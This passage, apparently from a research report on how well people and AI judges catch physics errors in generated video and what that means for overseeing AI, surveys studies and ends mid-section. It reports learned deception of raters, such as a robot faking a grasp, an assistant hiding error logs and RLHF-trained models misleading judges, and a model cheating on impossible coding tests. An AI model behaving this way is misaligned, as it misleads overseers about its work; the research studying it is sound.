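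Longer reasoning did little to correct these errors. Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model answered four versions of a question correctly on every try. With more reasoning, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon improved by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3.1 on visual ones. The visual tasks used still pictures, so they don't measure how well current models judge motion, but the result is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning hardly helped older models judge clips.

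AI judges can also share blind spots. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, although they seldom failed the other three. Using a panel of different AI models therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent.

People and models tend to fail on different questions, which is a reason to combine them. In Kelly and colleagues' study, people did best on visual questions and worst on logic and mathematics, while the models did the reverse. The researchers had selected questions that at least one model got wrong, which may have exaggerated the contrast.

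### Combining people with AI help

One way to combine human raters and AI is to let the AI judge the cases where it is confident and send the rest to people. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues (2024) presented this approach in an online post, also called *Human-AI Complementarity*, and Jain and colleagues (2025) report the experiments in full. Their AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time on 1,918 sentences. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

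The researchers then tested whether the AI could also help people with the difficult sentences. They checked for under-reliance, where a rater still gets the answer wrong when the AI is right, and over-reliance, where a wrong answer from the AI leads raters to do worse than they would have done alone.

Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict produced both the largest benefit and the most harm. When the AI was right, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to between 84% and 86%. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help. Showing only search results and quotations from web pages was safer. Accuracy rose to 79.3% when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help. With this kind of help, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy.

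Once raters had more practice, the search results and quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and a version that included the AI's verdicts and confidence reduced it. A team would therefore have to keep testing whether its assistant helps.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found much smaller gains when they extended the approach to eight sets of questions. The combined system was right 69.3% of the time and the AI alone 68.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI was wrong and the human majority right in only 8.9% of cases, so even a system that always chose correctly between them would have been right only about 78% of the time. On the questions about deception, the AI's confidence did not help identify its mistakes.

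They also showed people the AI's two most likely answers. This raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, so the help did not clearly make people better at catching the AI's mistakes. They call this over-reliance, but it does not fit Jain and colleagues' definition, because people did no worse than they had without help.

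Dong and colleagues tested this more directly by secretly altering some of the AI's scores before showing them to their 12 raters. The raters had already scored the videos on their own and knew that the AI could be wrong. They disagreed with 44% of the altered scores and 10% of the correct ones, a J of 0.34. They caught 55% of the scores that were off by four points on a five-point scale, but only 29% of those off by two. They seldom acted on their doubts, revising their own scores in 21% of cases when the AI's score was altered and 17% when it was correct. A team should therefore record its raters' disagreements with the AI as well as their revised scores, because the revised scores alone would leave out much of what the raters noticed.

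Showing raters evidence without a verdict should work well for categorical violations in video. For example, an assistant could show a street before and after a bus passes, and the rater could see that a lamppost is missing. This kind of help is less useful for quantitative violations. If the assistant reports that a ball took 0.90 seconds to fall two metres, an ordinary rater won't know that it should have taken 0.64. The assistant would have to supply that number too, and the rater would have to trust it.

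## What happens when a model is trained on the ratings

A rater's hit rate applies only to the clips used to measure it. When a developer keeps only the clips that raters approve, or trains a generator to win their approval, the remaining faults are increasingly ones that raters don't notice.

Suppose a generator makes 1,000 clips, of which 200 have an obvious violation, 200 have a subtle one and 600 have none. A rater catches 90% of the obvious violations and 20% of the subtle ones, and wrongly rejects 10% of the clips with no violation. The approved set then has 20 clips with an obvious violation, 160 with a subtle one and 540 with none.

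The rater's screening has reduced faulty clips from 40% of the collection to 25%, but subtle violations now make up 89% of the faults, up from half. The rater caught 220 of the 400 faults in the original clips, or 55%. A second rater with the same abilities would catch only 50 of the 180 left in the approved clips, or 28%.

If the generator learned to make clips like the approved ones, and new raters with the same abilities filtered its output again, the mix would keep changing:

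| Rounds of selection | Clips with an obvious violation | Clips with a subtle violation | Share of all faults a rater would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 55% |
| 1 | 2.8% | 22.2% | 28% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 20.8% | 21% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 15.6% | 20% |

Obvious violations almost disappear after two rounds, while subtle ones are still slightly more common than at the start. In each round, the number of faulty clips of a given kind for every sound clip is multiplied by

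(1 − H) / (1 − F)

where H is the hit rate for that kind of fault and F is the false-alarm rate. The factor is 0.11 for the obvious violations and 0.89 for the subtle ones. If H is lower than F, so that Youden's J is negative, the factor is above 1 and selection makes the fault more common. This could happen with a false belief about motion. If raters rejected 5% of thrown balls that sped up after release and 10% of correct throws, ten rounds would raise the ratio of wrong throws to correct ones by about 70%.

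The table assumes that raters have an independent chance of catching each subtle violation in every round. If they share a blind spot, they will miss the same violations each time. Besides filtering out violations, training can lead a generator to make kinds of clip that were not among the original 1,000, with faults that nobody has tested the raters on.

### A hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case from research by Christiano and colleagues, in which people chose which of two short clips of a simulated robot came closer to the goal. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, and the robot learned from it by trial and error.

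One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The people rating it saw a flat picture and could not judge depth, so they approved the fake grasps. Nothing in the robot's training distinguished a real grasp from one that looked real from that angle.

The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge and solved this particular problem. They could do that only because they had noticed the trick and knew what information the raters lacked.

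Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) discuss a case like this in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* under "partial observability", where the rater sees only part of what happened. They point out that limited time or attention can have the same effect even when everything is on the screen. They think better methods of collecting feedback could reduce partial observability. But they consider it a fundamental limitation of training on human feedback that a model may exploit the gap between what is good and what people rate as good.

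### What a partial view rewards

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) modelled this training mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the rater sees some observations, forms a belief about what probably happened, and tends to prefer the behaviour that seems better under that belief. With enough comparisons, training finds the behaviour that looks best to the rater, which may not be the best behaviour.

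For any behaviour, on average,

apparent value = real value + overestimation − underestimation

Suppose training produces a behaviour that looks better than the best possible one but is really worse. Its apparent value minus its real value must then be higher than for the best behaviour. Lang and colleagues prove that the rater must therefore overestimate it more than the best behaviour (deceptive inflation), underestimate it less (overjustification), or both. "Deceptive" refers to the false belief the behaviour produces, and the proof does not require the system to intend anything.

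In one example, an AI assistant installs software, and a person rates its work after reading the log. The assistant can run a command that hides error messages. If the person tends to assume that no message means no harm was done, the assistant gets a better rating for hiding a failed installation than for reporting it. This is called deceptive inflation. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and a suspicious person may assume that the assistant skipped it. The assistant therefore learns to prove that it did the work by printing a long log, even though the person would rather not read one. This is called overjustification. Making raters more suspicious can therefore replace deceptive inflation with overjustification.

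The theorem covers cases where the same events always produce the same observations. It also applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model.

Lang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by telling the training system what the rater could see and would believe. In four small simulations where ordinary training failed, this produced the best behaviour in three, though they attribute one of the three to luck. The method needs an accurate model of the rater's beliefs, and even then the ratings may not contain enough information. If two outcomes look identical to the rater, no number of ratings will show that one is much worse.

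### More approval without more correct answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training used on the grasping robot. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs, two tasks with known right answers. People judged work produced before and after this training without knowing which model had produced it. The 35 people who judged answers had three minutes for each, and the ten students who judged programs had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests.

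| Task | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong work approved before training | Wrong work approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases.

In the worked example, raters do worse because selection removes the easy faults, but that can't fully explain these results. Wen and colleagues calculated the last two columns using only the problems that both versions of a model got wrong, so the questions were equally hard before and after training. The wrong work looked more convincing after training. The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could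 pass all of the three to five tests that a student wrote, while the untrained model's faulty programs usually failed the first test.

The students didn't try less hard. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

Wen and colleagues had found that students mostly ran a few simple tests, so instead of using human ratings, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available. This reward matched the students' verdicts almost as well as the students matched each other, but it is still a stand-in for human approval. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the faulty reward caused the problem, rather than further training in general.

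The models were small even for 2024, and the judges worked under time limits. The study is good evidence that ordinary training can raise approval without raising correctness, but it can't show how large the effect is in current models or in video.

### Video models that move less

A video generator can easily avoid visible mistakes by showing less movement. For example, it can leave a vase on the table instead of showing it fall and break, which it might get wrong.

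Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) found in *DenseDPO* that ordinary preference training encourages video generators to produce less movement. They generated two five-second clips for each of 30,000 descriptions and asked people which was better. Often one clip was clean but nearly still, while the other showed the requested movement with distorted limbs or flicker. People tended to choose the clean one. After the generator was trained on about 10,000 clear preferences, its score for amount of movement fell from 83.7 to 72.6 on one set of descriptions and from 84.2 to 80.3 on another.

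The clips did improve in other ways. On the second set, a score for consistency over time rose from 0.354 to 0.636, and one for visual quality from 0.192 to 0.371. In one example, the original generator gave a dancer deformed limbs. Preference training corrected the limbs but left the dancer almost motionless.

Some of the gain in consistency may come from the loss of movement, since a still scene is easier to keep consistent. To separate the two, Wu and colleagues made each pair of clips by adding noise to the same real video and having the generator restore it, so the clips had similar movement but different details. People judged each second separately, because in over 60% of pairs each clip was better than the other at some point. The generator trained on these labels kept its original amount of movement and had almost the same consistency score, 0.632, so most of the improvement didn't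 depend on reducing movement.

These scores still don't measure whether the physics was right. Part of the software that produced them was trained on human preferences, so it may miss the same errors people miss. A limb that keeps its shape is a physical improvement, but a ball can stay sharp and consistent while falling too slowly.

Overall preference is even less informative. In the *Step-Video-T2V Technical Report* (2025), three people compared clips made with and without preference training for each of 300 descriptions. The trained version won by 55% to 45%, counting ties as half a win. This modest gain could have come from better physics, better-looking pictures or a closer match to the description.

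### Rewards from measured motion

Developers can also train generators without asking anyone which clip looks better. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion*, use a real clip as the preferred one in each pair and a reversed, shuffled or corrupted copy as the rejected one, so the right answer is known in advance. However, a reversed clip is not always physically impossible, and a generator's own mistakes may not resemble a shuffled clip.

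Other developers measure the motion in each generated clip and reward the generator when that motion obeys a physical law. *Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey of training methods, describes a growing range of such rewards, which are meant to score clips on objective physical plausibility instead of subjective visual cues.

Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, built a reward for falling, thrown and sliding objects, all of which should have constant acceleration. Their software estimates how far things move between frames and checks whether the speed changes by the same amount each time:

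vₜ₊₁ − 2vₜ + vₜ₋₁ = 0

Here v is the speed in successive frames. A ball that moves 2, 4 and then 6 pixels passes, because 6 − 8 + 2 = 0. But a ball that moves 0.5, 1 and then 1.5 pixels also passes, so the rule alone does not ensure that gravity has the right strength.

This reward also has a simpler loophole, because the equation holds perfectly when nothing moves and every speed is zero. When Le and colleagues trained a generator on this reward alone, objects vanished from some of its clips. They prevented this by adding a second reward for keeping the generated scene similar to a simulated one.

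Training with both rewards reduced the error in acceleration by 8% and the error in position by 12%. Training with the motion reward alone reduced acceleration error by 24% but position error by only 4%. Judging by acceleration alone would therefore favor the motion-only version, even though it made objects disappear.

*PhysRVG* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a different loophole. The researchers gave a generator the first frames of a real video and rewarded it for keeping each object close to its real path. After training, the generator tended to produce simple straight-line motion and avoid collisions. A collision lasts only a few frames, so it has little weight in an average over the whole clip. The researchers corrected this by giving more weight to frames around a collision.

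In the finished generator's videos, objects were about 15 pixels from their real paths on average, compared with 113 for the closest comparable model, which also started from several frames of video. But the generator had been trained on this measure. Its advantage was much smaller on a separate test of physical common sense, where it scored 0.44 and the other model scored 0.38.

People can easily see many of the faults that measured rewards let through, such as a missing ball. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that write programs for robots, describes a comparison of automatically written rewards. Nine simulated robots scored well at walking or crawling, but people judged the movements of all nine unnatural. A reward based on approval tends to leave faults that people can't see, so having similar people check again is less useful. Measurement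 and human judgement are therefore good checks on each other, provided the developer doesn't train on both.

### AI judges that accept failures

An AI judge can replace the human rater, but it also has blind spots. Li and colleagues find that AI judges of robot tasks "tend to accept failures as successes" in studies that report the kind of mistake. One judge was right at 93.3% of 90 checkpoints, and all of its mistakes were false approvals. Another approved 61 of 101 failed attempts. On FailBench, a test of how well such judges recognise failure, the best of 13 judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 (a Youden's J of 0.54). On assembly tasks that involve a lot of contact between parts, none exceeded 0.60 (a J of 0.20).

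Training a model against a judge like this can make the judge's mistakes more common. In *CriticHack* (2026), researchers trained a robot to open a particular drawer, using a reward model that scored each attempt from camera images. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. When the researchers trained the robot on the simulator's record of success instead, only the success rate clearly rose. They found the same problem with a second reward model and on a physical robot.

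This can happen even if the judge gives successes the highest scores, because many training methods reinforce any attempt that scores above its group's average. Suppose that seven of ten attempts barely move and score 0.1, two open the wrong drawer and score 0.6, and one succeeds and scores 0.9. The average is 0.28, so training reinforces opening the wrong drawer as well as the right one. If successes become common, the average should rise above 0.6 and training should start to discourage opening the wrong drawer. But that correction depends on the judge scoring successes higher, and one of the reward models in *CriticHack* scored the success higher in only 37% of comparisons between a success and a wrong-object failure.

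A test of overall accuracy alone can miss this weakness. The same reward model ranked successes above failures 81% of the time when all kinds of failure counted. When the researchers examined how it scored particular failures, they correctly predicted which of three arrangements in a stacking task would cause trouble. Training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong object from 20% to 69% in that arrangement, but had no such effect in the other two.

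Faults can also become harder to detect even when nobody trains against the judge. Li and colleagues describe a study in which researchers improved a robot's control program using only successes that a simulator had confirmed. Its success rate rose from 66.8% to 97.0%. Failures in which the object hovered instead of coming to rest became much rarer, but an AI judge accepted 50.0% of those that remained, up from 31.1% before. More of the objects were hovering below the rim of a tray, where the judge seldom noticed the gap.

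### When ratings do improve physics

Training on ratings can still improve the physics in a model's clips, and in the worked example it removed more than half of the faulty ones. It works best when most faults are obvious, because raters then reject faulty clips far more often than correct ones.

The research that produced the misleading grasp also produced a success of this kind. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices, made in less than an hour of one person's time. OpenAI reports that this backflip was more elegant than one learned from a reward the researchers spent two hours writing. People can easily recognise a backflip, though it is hard to define in code, and they are unlikely to mistake a failed one for a success.

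Human ratings have also worked for training real robots. In an experiment that Li and colleagues describe, when people supplied the rewards, a robot arm's success rate rose from 5% to 75% at picking up and placing objects and from 10% to 90% at opening a drawer. With rewards from the best AI judge in the comparison, the rates reached 50% and 80%. People watching a real arm can usually tell whether an object has ended up in the right place, so their ratings nearly match the arm's actual success.

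Untrained viewers caught about half of the clear glitches in clips from 2025 video generators, so training such a generator on careful judgements of physics would probably also remove many faults before the subtle ones became the main problem. The evidence from video is weaker than the evidence from robots because the preference studies measured approval, movement and consistency instead of physical correctness.

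The benefit of training on the ratings should shrink as obvious faults disappear, but a developer can't tell from the ratings alone when that has happened. A rising approval rate could mean that the generator makes fewer mistakes or that raters notice fewer of them. To find out which, the developer has to check new clips from the trained generator with a method that wasn't used in training, such as comparing them with a simulation or having specialists examine them frame by frame.

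## The argument from physics ratings to AI oversight

A developer who wants to know whether a video generator's physics has improved can measure the clips or compare them with a simulation. Many tasks that people give to AI systems have no such check. If a system drafts a research plan and the reviewers like it, their approval may be the only evidence that the plan is sound. The studies of physics ratings give some reason to distrust that kind of evidence. The argument has five premises:

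1. Everyday physics is a favourable case for human raters, because everyone has a lifetime's experience of it.
2. Ordinary raters still miss whole classes of violation.
3. Raters tend to miss the same violations, so adding more raters does not remove the misses.
4. Training on ratings favours the errors that raters miss.
5. Tasks beyond a rater's knowledge are no easier to judge than everyday physics.

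Therefore, approval by ordinary raters is weak evidence that work on such tasks is correct.

We can put a number on "weak". If H is the rater's hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

odds of being correct after approval = odds before approval × (1 − F) / (1 − H)

The untrained viewers in the study by Zhang and colleagues caught 52.7% of the faulty clips and wrongly flagged about 9% of the real ones, so one viewer's approval multiplied the odds that a clip was fault-free by about 1.9. That would raise a 50% chance of being fault-free to about 66%. Approval from a rater who caught 90% of faulty clips and wrongly flagged 10% of real ones would raise the same 50% chance to 90%.

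### How well the premises hold

Nearly every adult knows that a ball can't pass through a brick, but raters can still miss a violation because it may last only a few frames in a corner of the screen. Someone who reviews a program or a report can reread any line. Raters might therefore do better on some written work than on clips, even if they know less about the subject.

The claim that raters miss whole classes of violation is slightly too strong. People did no better than chance when a moving object jumped behind a screen or when a reflection was off by one degree, and no viewer could see that the tea was supposed to be molasses. With most other violations, some people noticed the problem and some didn't. But the argument only requires that raters miss a large share of violations, which they do.

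Most of the evidence that raters miss the same things comes from outside physics. Combining fact-checkers' votes produced little more than a third of the gain expected if their errors were independent. The main video studies report averages or majority verdicts, which don't show whether different people missed the same clips. Raters probably do miss some of the same clips, but adding more raters should still correct some accidental misses.

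The evidence about training is better. After Wen and colleagues trained a model on a reward based on human judgements, people approved 65.1% of its wrong answers to reading questions, up from 41.0%. Even if they approved every correct answer, their approval would multiply the odds that an answer was correct by only 1.5 after training, compared with 2.4 before. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that users prefer fluent, agreeable answers that inspire confidence, even when these make them less sceptical. However, the premise applies only to the extent that a developer trains on ratings or on something that imitates them. A system trained to pass software tests would tend to develop other faults.

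The weakest premise is that tasks beyond a rater's knowledge are no easier to judge than generated video. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave 416 people recruited online 3,957 questions based on oversight work, such as recognising deception by an AI system. Without help, the majority verdict of three people was right for 89.7% of a set of detailed plans in which an AI agent would do something unsafe. That is much higher than the hit rate of Zhang and colleagues' viewers. The comparison is loose, because one figure is for groups and the other for individuals, and a hit rate doesn't show how many safe plans people rejected. But it suggests that people can judge some oversight tasks better than they judge generated video.

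A more careful version of the premise would compare the causes of error. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, list several reasons why people may misjudge an AI system's behaviour. Quick judgements are biased. Some questions need specialist knowledge, such as whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice. Others need more thought than a person can manage, such as how to design the best transit system, and some have answers that depend on a community's customs. A person rating a clip mostly contends with quick judgement and limited attention, while a person rating a transit plan may face all of these difficulties at once.

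If a task has the same causes of error as physics rating, and its raters also don't know the subject, a developer has no grounds to assume they will do better than the physics raters. This is a good reason to measure the error rate on the new task, since the physics results don't provide it.

### Watching a clip and weighing an argument

One objection is that people perceive motion automatically but review code or research deliberately, so skill at one may not predict skill at the other. The pendulum experiments support it, because students who were good at catching the ball were bad at drawing its path. A physics test score is therefore not a sound estimate of how well someone reviews code.

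But deliberate judgement has similar failures. The students in Wen and colleagues' study could test each program, and they still approved nearly half of the faulty programs from the trained model. Rating a clip is also partly deliberate. To notice that a lamppost is missing, a viewer has to search the scene and compare it with what they remember, much as a reviewer has to compare page 40 of a report with page 3.

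Irving and Askell leave open whether someone who judges well in one subject will judge well in another. They note that expertise often doesn't carry over, but that the ability to evaluate arguments might. One way to learn more is to have people reason about physics instead of watching physical events, as a team at OpenAI did in 2019.

### Debates about physics puzzles

The team was studying debate, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a person judges which gave the most true and useful information. The judge doesn't have to solve the whole question, because each debater can challenge the other's false claims, and then the claims offered to support them, until they disagree about something small enough for the judge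 to check. In an idealised version with perfect debaters, a judge with little computing time could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

Language models could not yet debate well, so the OpenAI team, which included Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano, used human debaters. One argued honestly for the right answer and the other argued for a wrong one. The team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. The puzzles have clear answers but confuse most people.

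In one puzzle, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts, and the question is what happens to the water level. The level stays the same. A 100-gram cube displaces 100 grams of water and melts into 100 grams of water, which fills the same space. The bubble makes the cube float higher, but its air weighs almost nothing, so it makes practically no difference to the level.

The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. In early debates, the two sides wrote freely. The honest side did not win reliably, even when capable, motivated judges spent about an hour and could question the debaters. The dishonest debater would pretend not to understand a question, or reply with a new one. A dishonest debater who spoke first could also divide the problem up in a misleading way and then say only true things within that framework.

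Ambiguous words caused more trouble. Suppose the honest debater says there are four prime numbers up to 10, and the dishonest one says there are five: three between 0 and 5 (2, 3 and 5) and two between 5 and 10 (5 and 7). Each half is true if "between" includes the endpoints, but the total counts 5 twice. In debates about ice, "the iceberg's displacement" could include the trapped air or leave it out, and the dishonest debater could switch meanings whenever someone challenged part of the argument.

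The table gives some of the rules that the researchers introduced in response, as Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe them.

| What the dishonest debater could do | New rule |
|---|---|
| Evade questions and change the subject | Both sides state claims and objections in a fixed form, and each new round deals with one disputed claim |
| Make true claims that are misleading together | The other side can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
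| Change the meaning of a word | The other side can cross-examine a copy of the debater, saved when the claim was made, which doesn't know what came later |
| Raise the same question again and again | A debater pays part of their score to choose the next topic |
| Overstate a probability | Scores depend on how accurate the probabilities are, instead of on who wins |

In the prime-number debate, the honest side could ask the saved copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the answer is no, the second half of the claim is false, because 7 is the only prime left. If the answer is yes, the two halves add up to five only by counting 5 twice, and the honest side can object that the halves don't support the total. Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the human debaters had to imitate this rule. In one version, they agreed to replay a round if an answer seemed to depend on what had happened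 since.

None of these rules solved what Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated arguments problem. The dishonest debater builds a long argument with a few false steps but doesn't know where they are. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but can't find the false steps either. If one step in 1,000 is false and the judge checks ten at random, the judge has a 1% chance of finding it.

The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones may be long too. Two honest arguments about the physics puzzles had each reached about 30 steps with less than half written out. A judge who was 99% sure of each of 30 steps would be only about 74% sure that all 30 were correct, if doubts about the steps were independent. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied.

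These debates suggest that lifelong experience with floating and falling objects doesn't protect people from a persuasive wrong argument, even when someone honest argues the other side. But the team chose puzzles that mislead people and mostly tested the rules on its own members, who were trying to find weaknesses in them, so the experiments show how a judge can go wrong but don't measure how often ordinary judges would.

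Misunderstandings can also defeat an honest debater. In an informal debate on theoretical computer science that Irving and Askell describe, a lay judge misread the question and chose the liar. The honest debater didn't notice the misreading, so never corrected it. In the next debate, a judge could ask questions throughout.

Some of the later protocols still need testing with people. AISI asks researchers to test whether cross-examination helps human judges, because more recent experiments have left it out. It also lists human trials of prover-estimator debate, a newer protocol with theoretical results about when debaters can avoid the obfuscated arguments problem.

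### When a program can do the checking

Some work can be checked without a human judging whether it is correct. A program can check every step of a formal proof, and tests can show whether code gives the expected output. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call a task "crisp" if it has clear criteria for success and experts reliably agree on the right answer. The argument from physics ratings has little force for crisp tasks.

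Bowkis and colleagues call other tasks "fuzzy" because it is harder to specify what makes an answer good, and reasonable experts may disagree. People can judge some fuzzy tasks easily, such as whether a picture contains a bus. The paper is concerned with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about the safety of a future AI system.

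A crisp task may also contain fuzzy decisions. An AI agent that searches another system for dangerous behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it finds. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but someone still has to decide whether it is the theorem they needed. AI systems can also try to cheat mechanical checks. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test from spring 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time.

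Mechanical checks have allowed AI systems to do useful safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents developed ways to reduce ten kinds of AI misbehaviour that benchmarks or automated audits could measure. According to the paper, this success may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

When no program can check a plan, raters may still catch gross errors, as they did with most of the unsafe plans. That is a good reason to keep raters, but their approval doesn't prove that a plan is safe, especially once a developer has trained an agent on their verdicts.

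### Experts and AI help

A developer could also replace ordinary raters with experts or give them better tools. Experts have knowledge that ordinary raters lack, but they can still overlook things, as when radiologists missed a picture of a gorilla in a lung scan. There are also too few experts to check everything AI systems produce.

AI help is cheaper, but it may not be enough. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith doubts that AI help would let average crowd workers evaluate new research in string theory. He distinguishes judging the work from judging the process that produced it, including how developers built and trained the AI system. Supervisors who can't follow the work might still learn something from the process.

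Shi, Christ and colleagues tested AI help on their safety questions. An AI model answered 65.3% of the questions correctly, and groups of three people without AI help answered 62.5% correctly. The people were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of questions, so combining their answers could have raised accuracy to as much as 78.0%, if the correct answer were always chosen when the two differed.

One kind of help showed people the model's three best answers in random order, with a reason for each. The other split a question into parts, filled in the answers a second model was confident about, and left the rest to the person.

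| Help given | Groups right when the model was wrong | Change when the model was right |
|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers | 20.6% (36.7% without help) | up 7.3 points |
| Question divided into parts | 21.8% (36.2% without help) | up 11.5 points |

People corrected fewer of the model's mistakes with either kind of help than without it. This doesn't show in overall accuracy, which barely changed (61.7% with the three answers and 64.5% with the divided questions). On the detailed unsafe plans, people were right 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with the three answers, and 84.9% with the divided questions.

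Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. In a set of questions about lying by AI systems, the three choices sometimes included the right answer when the model preferred a wrong one. In those cases, people who picked one of the three were right only 11% of the time, even though they couldn't see which one the model preferred. Dividing the questions into parts often left people little to do. On questions about different cultures, the model had already filled in 96% of the parts.

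The researchers also tried to choose between the human and AI answers afterwards, mainly by how confident each was. Across 260 combinations of data and method, even the best rule for each combination did on average 0.3 percentage points worse than using whichever of the two was more accurate overall.

The comparisons were observational, so the help may not have caused all of the difference. The results also cover only two kinds of help, both of which showed people the model's own answers. In earlier fact-checking experiments, search results and quotations were safer than a verdict. A frame counter or a ruler might be safer still, because its errors are unrelated to an AI judge's errors.

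### Scoring non-experts against experts

To test whether a kind of help works, researchers need questions that ordinary people find hard but experts can answer. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes such a test, based on a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra called sandwiching. The name refers to an AI model whose capability falls between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help. When the non-experts are satisfied, the experts check how well they did. The non-experts are in much the same position as people supervising a more capable AI system, except that the experts can tell the researchers when the non-experts are wrong.

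Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set came from specialist exams, and the other was about stories of around 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult. Participants could chat with an AI assistant that was often wrong. In place of experts, the researchers used published estimates, and the estimates for the stories came from people who had no time limit.

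| Who answered | Exam questions right | Story questions right |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people voting, without the assistant | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| The assistant alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people voting, with the assistant | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

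A simple measure of success is how much of the gap between non-experts and experts the help closes:

share of gap closed = (score with help − score without help) / (expert score − score without help)

For groups of four, the assistant closed 50% of the gap on the exam questions and 83% on the stories. Voting without the assistant raised accuracy on the stories by only 1.4 percentage points. No one in a group had time to read a whole story, so they all lacked much of the same information.

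The experiment was small, with 100 questions for each condition and five people for each task. The researchers excluded the best of the five people on each task because that person did better than the assistant even without help. This made sense for the design, but it made it harder to find people whom the assistant didn't help. Participants learned the right answer after each question, which wouldn't happen in real supervision, though they improved by only 0.7 percentage points on average between the first and second halves. They were also overconfident with the assistant. When the vote's confidence was 99%, the highest possible, its answer was right for only 81% of the exam questions and 88% of the story questions.

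Physics clips could work well in this kind of test. Untrained viewers would be the non-experts, an AI judge would help them, and a simulator or trained annotators would supply the right answers. Zhang and colleagues' annotators have already written 10,990 explanations of glitches, each with the time the glitch occurs. The AI judge would have to be more accurate than the viewers but still make mistakes. All ten models in Zhang and colleagues' comparison did worse than the viewers, so none would have qualified, but a newer or specially trained model might.

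Most of the requirements that Irving and Askell suggest for test questions in debate experiments also apply to this test. The researchers must know the right answer, a wrong answer must be plausible, and nothing irrelevant should reveal which is which. In Zhang and colleagues' viewer test, an artificial look could give the answer away. Simulated clips would avoid this, because the experimenter could change the strength of gravity in some of them and leave everything else the same. The judge also needs a few facts to check, such as the height of a table or the number of frames in a fall.

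The researchers should keep the right answers secret until the end and report separately on clips that the AI judge got wrong. They could then use Youden's J to calculate how much of the gap between unaided viewers and experts the help closed. If viewers had a J of 0.43 alone and 0.65 with help, and the experts had 0.95, the help would have closed 42% of the gap. A separate figure for each type of violation would be more useful than an overall average, because help that reveals vanished objects might not help viewers notice balls that fall too slowly.

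Clips would also suit experiments on debate. Irving and Askell describe a game in which two people argue over whether a picture shows a cat or a dog. The judge can't see the picture, but each debater may reveal a single pixel at the end. In informal play, the honest player usually won by narrowing the disagreement to smaller and smaller parts of the picture. In a physics version, each debater could reveal one frame or one measurement from a clip. If viewers still chose the wrong side, the experimenter could find out which fact had misled them.

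*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) also applies sandwiching to practical work, in this case to people who describe software in ordinary language and leave the programming to an AI system. The study examines whether the system has understood what they want, because checking all the finished code would take too much expertise.

### When experts disagree

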